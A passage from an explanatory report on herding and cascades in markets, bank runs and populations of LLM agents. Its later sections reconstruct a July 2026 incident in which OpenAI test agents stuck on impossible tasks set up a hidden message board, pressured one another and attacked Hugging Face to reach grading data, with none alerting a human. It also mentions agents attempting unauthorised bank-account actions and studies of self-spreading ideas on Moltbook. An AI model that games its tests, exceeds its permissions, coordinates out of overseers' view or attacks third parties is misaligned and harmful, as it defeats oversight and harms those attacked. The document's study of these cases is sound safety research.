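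This protection fails if traders know something about the earlier trades that the market maker doesn't. In a second version of the model, there is only a 15 percent chance that any news has changed the share's value, and without news all trading is random. A trader who receives a signal knows that there is news, and that each earlier trade had a 95 percent chance of coming from someone with a signal. The market maker knows neither, and so raises the price only slightly after each purchase. By Hansen and Lee's formulas, the price is about 58 after two purchases, while a trader with a bad signal values the share at 68.6. She buys despite her signal, and so do the traders after her, until the market maker has raised the price above their valuation. If traders realise that purchases made regardless of signals reveal nothing, this happens after the fifth purchase in a row.

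In a third version the price stays fixed at 50, and the original cascade returns. Once purchases outnumber sales by two, everyone should buy.

In a 2009 paper, Cipriani and Guarino tested the first two versions on 32 finance professionals in London. In the first version it is always profitable to follow one's own signal, but the professionals bought on a good signal and sold on a bad one in only 46 percent of decisions. In around 20 percent, they would have acted the same way whichever signal they had. When they traded regardless of their signal, they went against the earlier trades more often than with them. Herding was rare, as the theory predicts, but not because the professionals followed their signals, as the theory assumes.

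The model also needs independent signals. In Begin and colleagues' prediction market, agents bet on an answer only if their confidence in it exceeded its current price, yet they were still wrong together on hard questions.

### Why it can be rational to run on a sound bank

*Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity* (Diamond and Dybvig, 1983) starts from the fact that banks take deposits that people can withdraw at any time and lend the money for years. Suppose 100 people have each deposited $100. The bank keeps $2,000 in cash and has lent out $8,000, which the borrowers will repay next year with 15 percent interest. If the bank needs money sooner, it can sell the loans for only 70 cents on the dollar. Each depositor can withdraw $100 today or wait for $110 next year, if the bank can still pay it then.

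Twenty people need their money today whatever happens, and the cash covers them. Every withdrawal beyond that forces the bank to sell $143 worth of loans to raise $100, which leaves less for those who wait:

| People who withdraw today | 20 | 30 | 38 | 40 | 50 | 60 | 76 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What each person who waits will get | $110 | $108 | $101 | $99 | $85 | $66 | $0 |

Waiting pays better than taking $100 today if 38 or fewer people withdraw, and worse if more do. If all 100 try to withdraw, the bank can raise only $7,600, so the first 76 in line get their money and the last 24 get nothing.

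Each of the 80 depositors who could wait does best by doing what the other 79 do. In Granovetter's terms, they all have the same threshold, 39 withdrawals. If a false alarm led 19 of them to withdraw, on top of the 20 depositors who had to, the rest would therefore run too.

Diamond and Dybvig's model doesn't determine whether a run will occur. Goldstein and Pauzner (2005) addressed this by giving each depositor slightly different information about the bank's strength. Under their assumptions, depositors run if the bank's strength falls below a threshold, which is higher than the level at which the bank would fail without a run. A run can therefore depend on both real weakness and fear of what other depositors will do, which makes it hard to attribute an actual run to one cause.

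### August 2007: similar portfolios and forced sales

Between 7 and 9 August 2007, several hedge funds that used computers to choose shares suffered some of the worst losses in their history, although the wider US market rose on the first two of those days. Khandani and Lo had no access to the funds' accounts, so in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2007) they simulated a simple strategy of the same general type, which buys shares that did worse than average on the previous day and bets against those that did better. It lost 1.2, 2.8 and 2.9 percent on the three days, then gained 5.9 percent on 10 August.

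Khandani and Lo's explanation is that at least one large fund sold its shares in a hurry, perhaps to cover losses on mortgage investments. Other funds had bought many of the same shares partly with borrowed money, so a small loss could force them to sell a lot. A fund with $10 million of its own and $70 million of loans can hold $80 million in shares. If the shares fall by 2 percent, the fund loses $1.6 million and has $8.4 million left. To hold eight times its own money again, it must sell about $11 million in shares, or 14 percent of its holdings. These sales lower the share price, so the next fund loses money too.

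The rebound supports this account, because prices would probably not have recovered within a day if bad news about the companies had caused the losses. Copying probably mattered less during the week, since funds keep their holdings secret. The portfolios were alike beforehand because the funds drew on similar data and research, and each fund then reacted to its own shrinking capital. Still, Khandani and Lo inferred all of this from prices, and some managers may have sold because they guessed that others were about to.

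### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by about 9 percent and recovered within the hour. Staff of the two main US market regulators published the official account, *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010*, that September. It traces the crash to a mutual-fund company that started a program at 2:32 pm to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to target 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

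High-frequency traders, whose computers hold positions only briefly, bought the first contracts and then traded them among themselves. In one 14-second period they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. This raised the trading volume, so the program sold faster. Meanwhile, prices had moved past preset limits, so many firms' automated systems stopped trading, which left few buyers.

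The selling program had a literal response curve, a fixed 9 percent of what everyone traded, but it responded to the amount of trading and not to anyone's decision to sell. The collective flight was among the buyers, who seem to have left mainly because the same price movements triggered similar limits, though each departure also made the next price movement larger. Ross and colleagues cite the crash as a case of algorithms with similar rules moving together, a description that fits the buyers better than the sellers.

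CME Group, which runs the futures exchange, disputed the official account, pointing out that the program accounted for less than 9 percent of the volume while it ran and did more than half of its selling as prices recovered. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2017) examined transaction records and found that the most active high-frequency traders kept to their usual trading pattern as prices fell. This is evidence that they did not panic or begin to imitate one another.

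In 2015 US prosecutors also charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, who later admitted to placing large sell orders that he intended to cancel. Anyone who sold because of those orders was copying sales he never intended to make. How much the orders contributed to the crash is still disputed.

### The bank runs of March 2023

Silicon Valley Bank had put much of its customers' money into long-term bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. On 8 March 2023 it announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. The next day depositors asked to withdraw more than $40 billion, about a quarter of all deposits. The bank expected requests for another $100 billion on 10 March, but regulators closed it that day.

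Depositors who withdrew late had a lot to lose, because 94 percent of the deposits were uninsured. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (Rajan and Ruaño, 2026) estimates how much the bank could have repaid in a full run. At the end of 2022 it had $13 billion in liquid assets and $174 billion in long-term ones, and it owed depositors $173 billion. If it had sold the long-term assets at 85 cents on the dollar, it could have paid 93 cents for each dollar of deposits.

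All three causes of joint movement were present. The 8 March announcement gave every depositor the same bad news on the same day. Many depositors were young technology companies with the same investors, some of whom advised the companies they had funded to move their money, which is a form of organisation. The companies' founders could also see one another's alarm on social media.

Two studies help to separate these. Cipriani, Eisenbach and Kovner (2024), in *Tracing Bank Runs in Real Time*, used records of payments between banks and found that 22 banks suffered runs that month, though only two failed at the time. A small number of large depositors drove the outflows, and the banks that suffered runs tended to have weak balance sheets. But many equally weak banks had no run, and those that did were disproportionately publicly traded, so everyone could watch their share prices fall. Weakness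 alone therefore can't explain which banks lost deposits, and depositors apparently also needed a signal that others could see.

*Social Media as a Bank Run Catalyst* (Cookson et al., 2023) found that banks that were tweeted about more before the crisis lost more of their stock-market value during it, after allowing for bond losses and uninsured deposits. Hour by hour, more tweets about a bank predicted further losses, and tweets from the start-up community had a stronger effect. This suggests that depositors influenced one another, but people also tweet more when there is more bad news, and a fall in a bank's share price doesn't show that depositors withdrew their money.

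Of the three episodes, the 2023 runs are the best evidence of people reacting to one another's behaviour, though even these runs began after the bond losses.

### A simulated run with language models as depositors

Rajan and Ruaño tried to reproduce the bank runs of March 2023 using a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, as the depositors. They simulated Silicon Valley Bank, First Republic (a larger bank that came under pressure next and failed on 1 May) and a safer regional bank, with 50 depositors each. A bank pays withdrawals from cash first, then sells long-term assets at a discount of 10 to 15 percent. It can process at most a tenth of its initial deposits per round. Regulators seize it once withdrawals reach a set share of deposits, which is 25 percent for Silicon Valley Bank and 35 percent for First Republic.

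In each round, the model receives a description of one depositor's situation: the bank's finances, whether insurance covers the deposit, the depositor's tolerance for risk, the share of depositors who withdrew in the last round, and recent posts by the depositor's contacts. It answers "withdraw" or "stay" and can write a post, which the depositor's contacts read one round later. A few depositors have very many contacts, in line with Twitter data from the crisis, and some depositors link Silicon Valley Bank to First Republic.

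Rajan and Ruaño checked the model's behaviour by giving it a choice from a laboratory experiment with people. The options were a fragile bank with a higher return and a safer one with a lower return. As the fragile bank became more vulnerable, the model moved towards the safer bank and withdrew early more often, as people had, but its answers varied less than theirs. Adding worked examples to the prompt made the model match the human results less closely.

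In the main language-model run, Silicon Valley Bank failed after losing 30 percent of its deposits, First Republic failed after losing 40 percent, and the regional bank survived with a loss of 6 percent. The order matches the real one, but Rajan and Ruaño scripted part of Silicon Valley Bank's decline, so only the outcomes for the other banks can count as results.

They then varied the settings, with 245 combinations and 20 runs of each, or 4,900 in all. One setting was the spillover rate, which governs how strongly alarm about Silicon Valley Bank affects the other banks' depositors. They also switched off the ways in which a run could spread to First Republic:

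| What connects the two banks' depositors | Runs in which First Republic failed |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 of 20 |
| Spillover of alarm only | 1 of 20 |
| Social network only | 1 of 20 |
| Linked depositors only | 4 of 20 |
| Linked depositors and social network | 13 of 20 |
| All three | 17 of 20 |

The study's most useful finding is that linked depositors and a social network had a much larger effect together than separately, because linked depositors carry the alarm to a new bank and the social network spreads it there.

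The evidence for a tipping point is less convincing. Rajan and Ruaño report a sharp change near a spillover rate of 0.10, above which First Republic fails in most runs. But at a rate of 0.15 it failed in 35 to 55 percent of runs, depending on the other settings, and with the settings based on Twitter data it failed in 13 of 20 runs with no spillover. These figures look more like a gradual rise. Their comparison with theory also contains an error. According to them, a standard model predicts that more than 99 percent of Silicon Valley Bank's depositors would withdraw. But in their formula, depositors withdraw only if their signal of the bank's strength is below 0.25, and they put that strength at 0.93, so the formula predicts almost no withdrawals.

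The simulation can't show whether language models herd without being told to, because the prompt tells them that a depositor is more likely to withdraw if many contacts are worried or if many people withdrew in the last round. When Rajan and Ruaño replaced the language model with a simple formula based on similar factors, the tipping point did not change. The 4,900 simulation runs show how far a bank run can spread if depositors follow this imitation rule.

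### Depositors that see only the bank's finances

Fu, Xu and Ren (2026), in *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, give their agents much less social information. Fifteen depositors, all running on the same model, decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw from a bank that would survive if they stayed. Each sees its own account and the bank's finances as of the previous round, but not any other individual's choice, and the depositors can't communicate.

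Fu and colleagues also tested two other situations. In one, eight lenders must decide whether to renew their loans to a borrower whose investments have not yet paid out. In the other, 15 backers decide whether to pledge money to a project that needs 14 pledges. Each of seven models played each game five times:

| Successes out of 5 | GPT-sol | GPT-terra | Claude Sonnet | GLM | Qwen | DeepSeek | MiniMax |
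|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank survives | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| Borrower survives | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Project launches | 4 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The bank failed in 77 percent of all simulations and the borrower in 83 percent, but only 23 percent of projects failed to launch. The payoffs explain much of this difference, because a backer who hesitates delays the others a little, while a depositor who leaves forces the bank to sell assets at a loss. No model was calm in every setting. For example, the bank always survived when DeepSeek agents were the depositors, but the borrower always failed when they were the lenders.

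Fu and colleagues deliberately chose conditions close to the boundary between survival and failure, so these rates are not forecasts for real banks. Even under more favourable conditions, the bank survived in only 3 of 20 runs in a test with four of the models.

The agents report a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing an action, and the software then draws the outcome at random. This makes early withdrawals likely even when the reported probabilities are low. An agent that reports 5 percent in each of 12 rounds has a 46 percent chance of withdrawing at some point. These chance withdrawals weaken the bank, which gives the other agents good reason to withdraw too. The average reported probability rose to about 53 percent, which suggests that the agents were reacting to the bank's worsening finances and so, indirectly, to one another. But the agents were also copies of one model reading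 the same figures, which could itself explain why they acted alike. Only a comparison with depositors that can't see the bank's finances could separate the two explanations.

### Do language models herd less than professionals?

Hansen and Lee, economists at the Federal Reserve, reached a more reassuring conclusion when they repeated Cipriani and Guarino's stock-market experiment with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Nova Pro. They gave the models instructions like those the professionals had received, along with a record of earlier trades and of the models' own reasoning.

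When the price adjusted fully to each trade, the models followed their signals in 61 percent of decisions, compared with 46 percent for the professionals. When the market maker was unsure whether there was any news, the figures were 97 and 51 percent. The models did not herd in either case. The few times they ignored their signals, they traded against the crowd.

When the market maker was uncertain, herding would have been more profitable in over a third of decisions, but the models never herded in those cases. Their written reasoning shows why. In nearly two thirds of the passages, they worked out the share's value from their own signal and ignored what earlier trades had revealed. One agent with a bad signal bought at 15.52 because it valued the share at 30, although four of the six earlier traders had sold.

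When Hansen and Lee told the models under what conditions following others would be profitable, herding rose to 47 percent of decisions, and the models' average payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 units of the experiment's currency. A trading firm would probably train or instruct its agents to make money, so this version of the experiment may be closer to commercial use. The models were also sensitive to details that should not matter. When red stood for a good signal and green for a bad one, Claude 3.5 traded the wrong way every time, while Claude 3.7 performed well.

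### Models that sell when prices fall

Hansen and Lee's traders each made one trade per round at a price set by a fixed formula. Wang and Saxena instead based their simulated market on how three newer models respond to falling prices. When it was shown no headline, GPT-5.6 Luna never traded in response to price changes. When the price had fallen by 6 percent in five minutes and its position was already losing money, DeepSeek V4 Flash sold in 89 percent of cases. Gemini 3.5 Flash also sometimes sold after falls, but it often bought.

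These differences determined how far the price fell after a large sale by an outside trader. The sale lowered the price by 2.6 percent when no agents took part, and no further when the agents behaved like Luna. With 300 agents that behaved like DeepSeek, the price fell by at least 5 percent in 94 percent of runs. When other agents' sales have lowered the price, an agent that sells because of the fall is in effect imitating them, even if it does not know they exist.

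A crash that started outside the agents deepened from 17.3 to 35.9 percent when 400 of the DeepSeek-like agents decided every minute instead of every four minutes. Wang and Saxena also tried stop-loss orders, which sell automatically once losses reach a limit. In 400 of 450 trials, the price fell by more than half because the first forced sales pushed other agents past their limits. Khandani and Lo's explanation for August 2007 is similar.

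Similar portfolios caused joint movement in the simulations by Ross and colleagues as well. Their agents all started with the same holdings, so they ran out of cash or shares at about the same time. In a separate test, seven models responded to 64 trading situations. After accounting for the gap between price and value, behaviour was more alike among the more capable models. Whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference. Seven models is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the errors that models from different companies share.

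*Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) reports that, even in ordinary trading, prices in simulated auctions among language models came less close to the level where supply meets demand than prices in auctions among people. *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (2026) found that model traders prompted to have a tendency to herd changed trading styles in ways that only partly matched theories of investor behaviour. Telling a simulated trader that it tends to herd may therefore not be enough to make it herd.

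### Why the results differ

The studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest, because the models faced different tasks. In Hansen and Lee's market, other people's trades only provide information, much of which the price already reflects. In the bank games, each withdrawal directly reduces what the others will get. An agent that ignores the crowd in the market and joins it in the bank games may be acting sensibly in both.

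The form of an agent's own information also seems to matter. Hansen and Lee's models received a signal with a stated accuracy of 70 percent, which made it easy to calculate an answer without considering the other agents. The agents in the song experiment had only lyrics and a persona's taste to weigh against a popularity count, and most of those models herded more than people did. Rajan and Ruaño's depositors had figures on the bank but also explicit advice to heed their neighbours. A real deposit agent will probably have something in between, such as a months-old balance sheet and that morning's news.

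Hansen and Lee also exclude monoculture from their definition of herding. Their finding that models follow their own signals is reassuring only if those signals differ. In the experiment, a computer drew each trader's signal at random, but real agents may all read the same report.

### What central banks and regulators have said

Regulators have worried mostly about agents that react alike. In April 2025 the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee warned that wider use of AI could lead firms to take similar positions and act alike under stress. An advisory committee of the European Systemic Risk Board, which monitors risks to the EU's financial system, published a report on AI that December. Ross and colleagues cite it for the concern that institutions using similar models will behave more uniformly and be harder to supervise.

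The warnings became more specific in 2026. In April, Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) quoted the Bank's deputy governor, Sarah Breeden, as saying its tests would focus on herding that could amplify sell-offs. In June she warned of a "market meltdown" if autonomous agents all respond to the same signal in the same way, according to The Next Web's *Bank of England’s Breeden warns AI agents could trigger market meltdowns* (2026). That would be a response to a common cause, not herding in the sense used here, so the Bank's tests will need to distinguish the two. Wang and Saxena report that, also in June, Democrats on the US House Financial Services Committee sent the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by trading agents.

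At the Federal Reserve's Jackson Hole conference in August, participants discussed more distant possibilities. Saphir, reporting for Reuters, describes one in which the Fed holds separate news conferences for people and machines so that people still have a chance to respond. In November the Bank of England's committee examined how automated decisions could affect markets when many agents respond to similar information or interact across institutions. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) summarises the committee's conclusion that such systems could amplify market volatility and pressure on firms' cash.

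Michael Barr gave his warning about faster bank runs in the same month. According to the Hong Kong newspaper 信報財經新聞's *AI丨聯儲局官員警告 智能體自動轉帳或加速銀行擠提* (2026), he added that large banks had already found agents attempting unauthorised actions in retail accounts. He called for checks that a customer has agreed to each specific action and for technical limits on what agents can do. The article also says that about 87 percent of respondents in the Fed's latest Financial Stability Report named AI as a major risk, though this figure reflects how worried they are more than how dangerous AI is.

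None of these statements describes a run that AI agents caused. The depositor inertia that Crosman reported makes such a run less likely. But a small number of large depositors drove the runs of 2023, and most of Silicon Valley Bank's deposits were uninsured. Agents that manage companies' cash could therefore matter much sooner than agents that manage household savings, even if far fewer people use them.

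## Observed cases: the July 2026 agent swarm and agent social networks

In July 2026, about 1,200 AI agents at OpenAI that were supposed to work separately found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reconstructs these events from the messages and from about 1,300 transcripts that include the agents' written reasoning. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

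### How the message board grew

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can exploit a given software flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of them, each with its own task. Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible. Agents that got stuck looked for other ways to pass and noticed traces of one another in a software repository they all used. On the evening of 8 July, one of them posted a request for help there.

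Three hours after that first message, 53 agents had posted on the board, and after six hours, 76 had. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had taken part and sent more than 70,000 messages and files.

The pattern of arrivals in the first hours suggests that many agents found the board independently while searching the same repository, rather than through a cascade. If each new user had brought in others at a steady rate, more agents would have arrived in the second three hours than in the first, but only 23 arrived in the second. Arrivals may also have slowed because there were few stuck agents left to attract. Many later users arrived because OpenAI launched more agents on 10 and 11 July.

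The spread of one habit on the board is easier to trace. On 9 July an agent created an inbox, a folder where others could leave it messages, but nobody used it. About five hours later another agent did the same, apparently without having seen the first. Some eight hours after that, an agent inspected someone else's inbox and decided to adopt "this new convention". This is the earliest clear case of copying that Wijk and colleagues found, and by then agents had apparently invented the habit at least twice. By 13 July more than 19,000 messages had used inboxes.

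### The turn on 11 July

Before the attack, the agents were working on several joint projects to get passing grades on impossible tasks. Some hoped that private data at Hugging Face would reveal how the test was graded. Early on 11 July, one agent reported a first successful intrusion, and a second agent reproduced it and posted the result. Hundreds of agents then stopped their other work, and the share of agents on the board taking part in the attack rose from about 20 percent to over 90 percent.

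The increase became steep at around 06:00 UTC, and the most agents joined between 08:00 and 09:00. Hundreds more switched at around noon, four hours before the next major breakthrough, so that breakthrough can't have drawn them in. Most of these reconstructed times are probably accurate to within minutes, but a few could be wrong by hours.

The figure of over 90 percent refers to the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack began, and some of them took part only briefly. They made up 480 to 533 of the roughly 700 participants. The other 170 to 220 must have arrived later, and Wijk and colleagues found that agents which discovered the board during the attack joined in very quickly. About 58 percent of all agents that ever used the board took part, but only a few percent of all the agents OpenAI had launched did.

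Many agents switched after a second one had reproduced the result, which resembles the quorums of fish schools. However, the second post also gave the others a tested method, so it could have persuaded them even if they ignored how many agents were involved.

At about 01:30 on 12 July, many agents, including the attack's main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues think an external process shut them down, partly because none of the agents had discussed a time at which many would run out of budget. On a chart, the simultaneous stop would look like collective flight.

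### The reasons the agents gave

Wijk and colleagues had an AI model label the reasons that appeared in the transcripts of 100 agents that joined during the peak hour. An agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Learning how the grader worked, or gaining access to it | 97 |
| Finding a solution to their task, or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Obtaining shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
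| Looking for anything useful | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent, or a division of labour | 25 |
| Resetting the software they had been told to attack | 25 |
| Helping peers or the group | 21 |

The agents' interest in the grader rested on a shared mistake. They had concluded from a paper about the test that the grader would reject answers found in an unintended way. As far as Wijk and colleagues know, OpenAI ran no such check. The agent that founded the board stated this belief as fact to a newcomer, and that newcomer became the board's most important coordinator. A false belief that agents first drew from a common source could therefore also spread through their messages.

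One agent recognised that the attack was outside its task but continued because "task impossible, peers doing it". Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* calls this the prevailing logic, but the labelled reasons don't support that claim. No label covered following the crowd, and only 21 agents mentioned helping others. However, a model may not mention peer influence, and one usually didn't in tests by Weng and colleagues.

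The labels are also uncertain. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check them in detail, and they used GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, for most of their analysis. They found that it made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading.

### What the agents had in common

About 95 percent of the agents involved in the attack ran on the same unreleased research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents also had similar problems. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI states that no model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks, and that these made up 93 percent of the tasks discussed on the board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely as any other to be discussed there. Agents that were allowed to reason for longer were also more likely to use the board.

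The agents' training was another common cause. Since May, agents in OpenAI's training runs had left notes for one another in the same kind of repository, and training had sometimes rewarded improvised communication. The research model had trained during this period. OpenAI had also trained its models to work together through an official tool, and it believes that this habit carried over to settings without the tool. An agent in a training run had also already searched Hugging Face for a missing file in May.

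In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, Anderson (2026) adds that agents were unlikely to discover the board unless they were already looking for ways to cheat. Those that found it may have been unusually receptive to messages that justified what they were already doing. An average agent might be much less likely to join such an attack, even if it saw the same messages.

These common causes explain well which agents reached the board and why they wanted the same thing, but they explain the timing less well. The agents already shared a model, a kind of task and a false belief on 10 July, when most were still working on other projects. The trigger on the 11th reached them through other agents' posts.

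### How much organisers explain

The board had organisers well before the attack. One agent sent hundreds of assignments, about a tenth of all those on the board while it was active. Some of the agents that received them then recruited others. Wijk and colleagues sampled 30 agents at random and found that nine had at some point received work that originated with this coordinator. Because the sample was small, the true share could be anywhere from about 17 to 48 percent.

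Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that thought they could no longer pass, and asked them to run experiments that might end their own attempts. They could be insistent. When one agent agreed but then tried to put off its experiment by two hours, another told it that the result could save hundreds, and the first agent apparently went ahead.

In *I study tribal psychology and build AI agents for my business students*, Morris (2026) argues that the agents were a tribe and not a swarm. A swarm's members react to their neighbours, whereas these agents developed shared rules, made sacrifices for the group and passed knowledge on to successors. This describes the long-running projects well, but it is less convincing for the rush on 11 July, because only 25 of the 100 agents that joined at its peak mentioned an assignment or a division of labour. The main coordinator of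 the earlier projects didn't lead the attack. One agent became a leader only after its own breakthrough that afternoon, when most of the others had already joined. Organisers probably did more to direct the participants than to recruit them.

Agents also spread restraint through the board at times. When one agent fell silent after a risky experiment, others warned everyone not to repeat it, and the agents became much more cautious about such attempts. Another agent asked the others for consent to email the owner of a private dataset and dropped the plan when a single agent objected. Objections to the attack as a whole had no such effect. One agent decided the attack was malicious and stayed out. Hardly any agents considered alerting a human, and none did.

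### The missing comparison

The agents almost certainly influenced one another, since they read, reproduced and built on each other's posts. It is much less clear whether they responded to the number of participants or only to the news that the attack was working. If they responded to the number, each new participant would have made the next more likely to join, even if it contributed nothing useful. If they responded only to the news, one credible post could have led hundreds of agents to join at once, and hiding the number of participants would have made little difference.

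Separating these explanations would require agents that ran the same model on equally hopeless tasks but never saw the board. If many of them had also turned to Hugging Face, a common cause would explain much of the attack. Wijk and colleagues couldn't make this comparison because their main set of transcripts contained only agents that had interacted with the board. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents that day and afterwards, so the records of those agents might include a suitable group.

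An experimenter could also measure an agent's response curve by showing it the announcement of the intrusion with different numbers of participants. But OpenAI has deactivated the research model and didn't let Wijk and colleagues query it. The same experiment would be possible with GPT-5.6 Sol, although that model accounted for only about 5 percent of the agents.

On the present evidence, a common cause brought the agents together, and posts by other agents then turned most of them towards one target. The episode is a good example of mass adoption among AI agents, and probably of a cascade. It does not prove herding, because most participants thought the attack might help them pass, and many may not have had to set aside their own judgement to follow the crowd.

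### How much of Moltbook was human

Moltbook, a discussion forum for AI agents, opened to the public on 28 January 2026. Its agents soon appeared to be founding a religion and writing manifestos against humanity, which looked like fads spreading among them. Li (2026), in *The Moltbook Illusion*, analysed 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments from the first two weeks and concluded that people were behind most of the activity that had attracted attention.

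Most agents on Moltbook used OpenClaw, software that wakes an agent at regular intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the forum and decide whether to post. Human prompts can come at any time, so Li used the regularity of an agent's posts to estimate how independently of humans it acted. Li divided the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts by the average gap. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, 15.3 percent scored below 0.5, and Li treats these agents as autonomous. Another 54.8 percent scored above 1, which Li treats as a sign of human influence.

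The method probably misses some autonomous agents. An agent that wakes exactly every four hours and has a 50% chance of posting each time would score about 0.7, in the unclear range, even though no human intervened. Random decisions of this kind can't push the score above 1, but a change in the agent's schedule or posting rate can.

An accidental test supports the classification. A security breach took Moltbook offline for 44 hours, and owners then had to log their agents back in. Of the agents that posted within six hours of the restart, 87.7 percent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 percent overall. The irregular agents evidently had attentive owners, though this doesn't prove that those owners were responsible for particular posts.

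Li traced six viral phenomena to their origins, and none began with a clearly autonomous agent. Four accounts produced 32 percent of all comments in tightly coordinated bursts, and their share of activity fell to 0.5 percent after the platform intervened. Someone who saw only the comment count could have mistaken these bursts for a popular movement.

### What spread from agent to agent

Studies of influence between Moltbook agents seem to contradict one another. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (2026) found that commenting on a post had no measurable effect on what an agent wrote about later. Any similarity between the post and the agent's later writing probably came from shared events, such as breaking news. *MoltNet* (2026), which followed 148,000 agents for a month, found that agents posted more after receiving many upvotes, that communities converged on their own norms,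 and that early hostile posts in a thread led to more conflict in the replies.

These results are compatible if a post influences agents mainly while it is in their prompt. An agent replying to a hostile thread has that thread in its prompt, but the next day its prompt may contain nothing about it. Li's data also suggest that influence fades quickly. The features Li tracked halved every 0.58 levels of reply in threads started by people and every 0.72 levels in autonomous ones. At those rates, 30 percent would remain after one level in the first group and 38 percent in the second.

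Even the effect within threads may not be contagion, because a provocative subject could produce both a hostile opening post and hostile replies. *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks* (2026) notes that links between posts and replies on Moltbook show association, not causation. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) found that activity and popularity on the platform followed statistical patterns like those of human groups. This similarity is weak evidence that agents imitate each other, especially if people prompted many of them.

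The way agents used the forum may have limited copying. According to Li, 85.9 percent of first contacts between agents came from finding a new post rather than from trending content, mentions or direct messages. These agents relied much less on popularity than those in the song experiment. Research summarised in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook* (2026) found that nearly all active agents were connected within a day but seldom returned one another's attention, so they mostly broadcast. *OpenClaw Agents on Moltbook* (2026) reports that potentially risky instructions were more likely than other content to draw replies that enforced norms.

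Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Viruses*, tested spread more directly with ideas designed to make agents pass them on. Some of these ideas spread well when agents met one at a time and exchanged private messages, but the same approach failed on a local copy of Moltbook. Agents trusted posts less than private messages, and unrelated posts diluted the idea. Even when a post persuaded its first reader, that reader's own posts didn't spread the idea, so the reproduction number was below 1. Only a version that relied partly on ordinary malicious software had moderate success. On the real Moltbook, the researchers found several attempts to start chains of transmission but no evidence of a very successful one.

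The OpenAI agents' message board was also public to its users, so public posting alone can't explain the difference. Papadopoulos and colleagues found that agents with their own task were less likely to pass an idea on, mainly because the task distracted them. In July, however, the OpenAI agents saw the joint project as a way to complete their tasks. A plausible explanation is that a movement spreads more easily when joining it seems to serve each agent's existing goal.

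### Agents that leave or flood a service

None of these studies and reports documents deployed agents abandoning or flooding a service because they saw others do so. The nearest case of flooding happened inside OpenAI, where heavy traffic from agents under test made the shared software repository unavailable late on 4 July. The agents were exchanging messages there at the time, but OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much of the traffic came from imitation. Anderson also describes tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which agents running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 coordinated through public code repositories, but they were cooperating rather than fleeing a service.

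Moltbook did lose many agents at once. Of the agents Li had originally classed as autonomous, 75.4 percent disappeared during the longer observation period. The most likely reason is the shutdown, after which an agent couldn't return until its owner noticed and logged it in again.

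## Predicting and detecting a cascade

Investigators reconstructed the July attack from logs after it had ended. An operator would prefer to know how prone a population of agents is to cascades before launching it, or at least to detect a cascade in time to act.

### Forecasting from a single agent

*Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* gives the most complete forecast so far. Baumann and Starnini simulated 1,000 agents deciding whether to share a social media post. Each agent saw only how many of the agents it followed had already shared the post. The researchers measured how a single agent responds, used the result to predict how far a post would spread, and then simulated the whole population to check the prediction.

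For the measurement, the researchers told mistral:7b, a small open model, that it was a social media user trying to maximise engagement. They showed it the post, told it that m of the k peers the user followed supported the post, and asked it to answer yes or no to sharing it. They repeated each question 200 times, for every possible m at 147 different values of k between 1 and 155, which took about two million queries per post. The proportion of "yes" answers is f(m, k), so each k has its own response curve.

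In the simulation, an agent that declines gets another chance each time one more of its contacts shares. The probability that it has shared by the time m contacts have done so is therefore

F(m, k) = 1 − [1 − f(1, k)] · [1 − f(2, k)] · … · [1 − f(m, k)]

If the agent has a 10 percent chance of sharing after the first contact, 20 percent after the second and 40 percent after the third, the chance that it declines all three times is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.6, or 43 percent, so F is 57 percent.

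The last step resembles Granovetter's calculation for crowds, except that each agent counts only its own contacts. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen link leads to an agent that has shared. Then

q = s + (1 − s) · Σ (kpₖ/z) · A(k, q)

where s is the proportion of agents that share at the start and kpₖ/z is the chance that the link leads to an agent with k contacts, as in Watts's model. A(k, q) is the average of F over the possible numbers of sharers among that agent's other k − 1 contacts. One starts with q at zero, calculates the right-hand side, puts the result back in as the new q, and repeats until q stops rising. With the curves in hand, this takes a computer moments for any network and needs no further queries to the model.

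### Two of ten and twenty of a hundred

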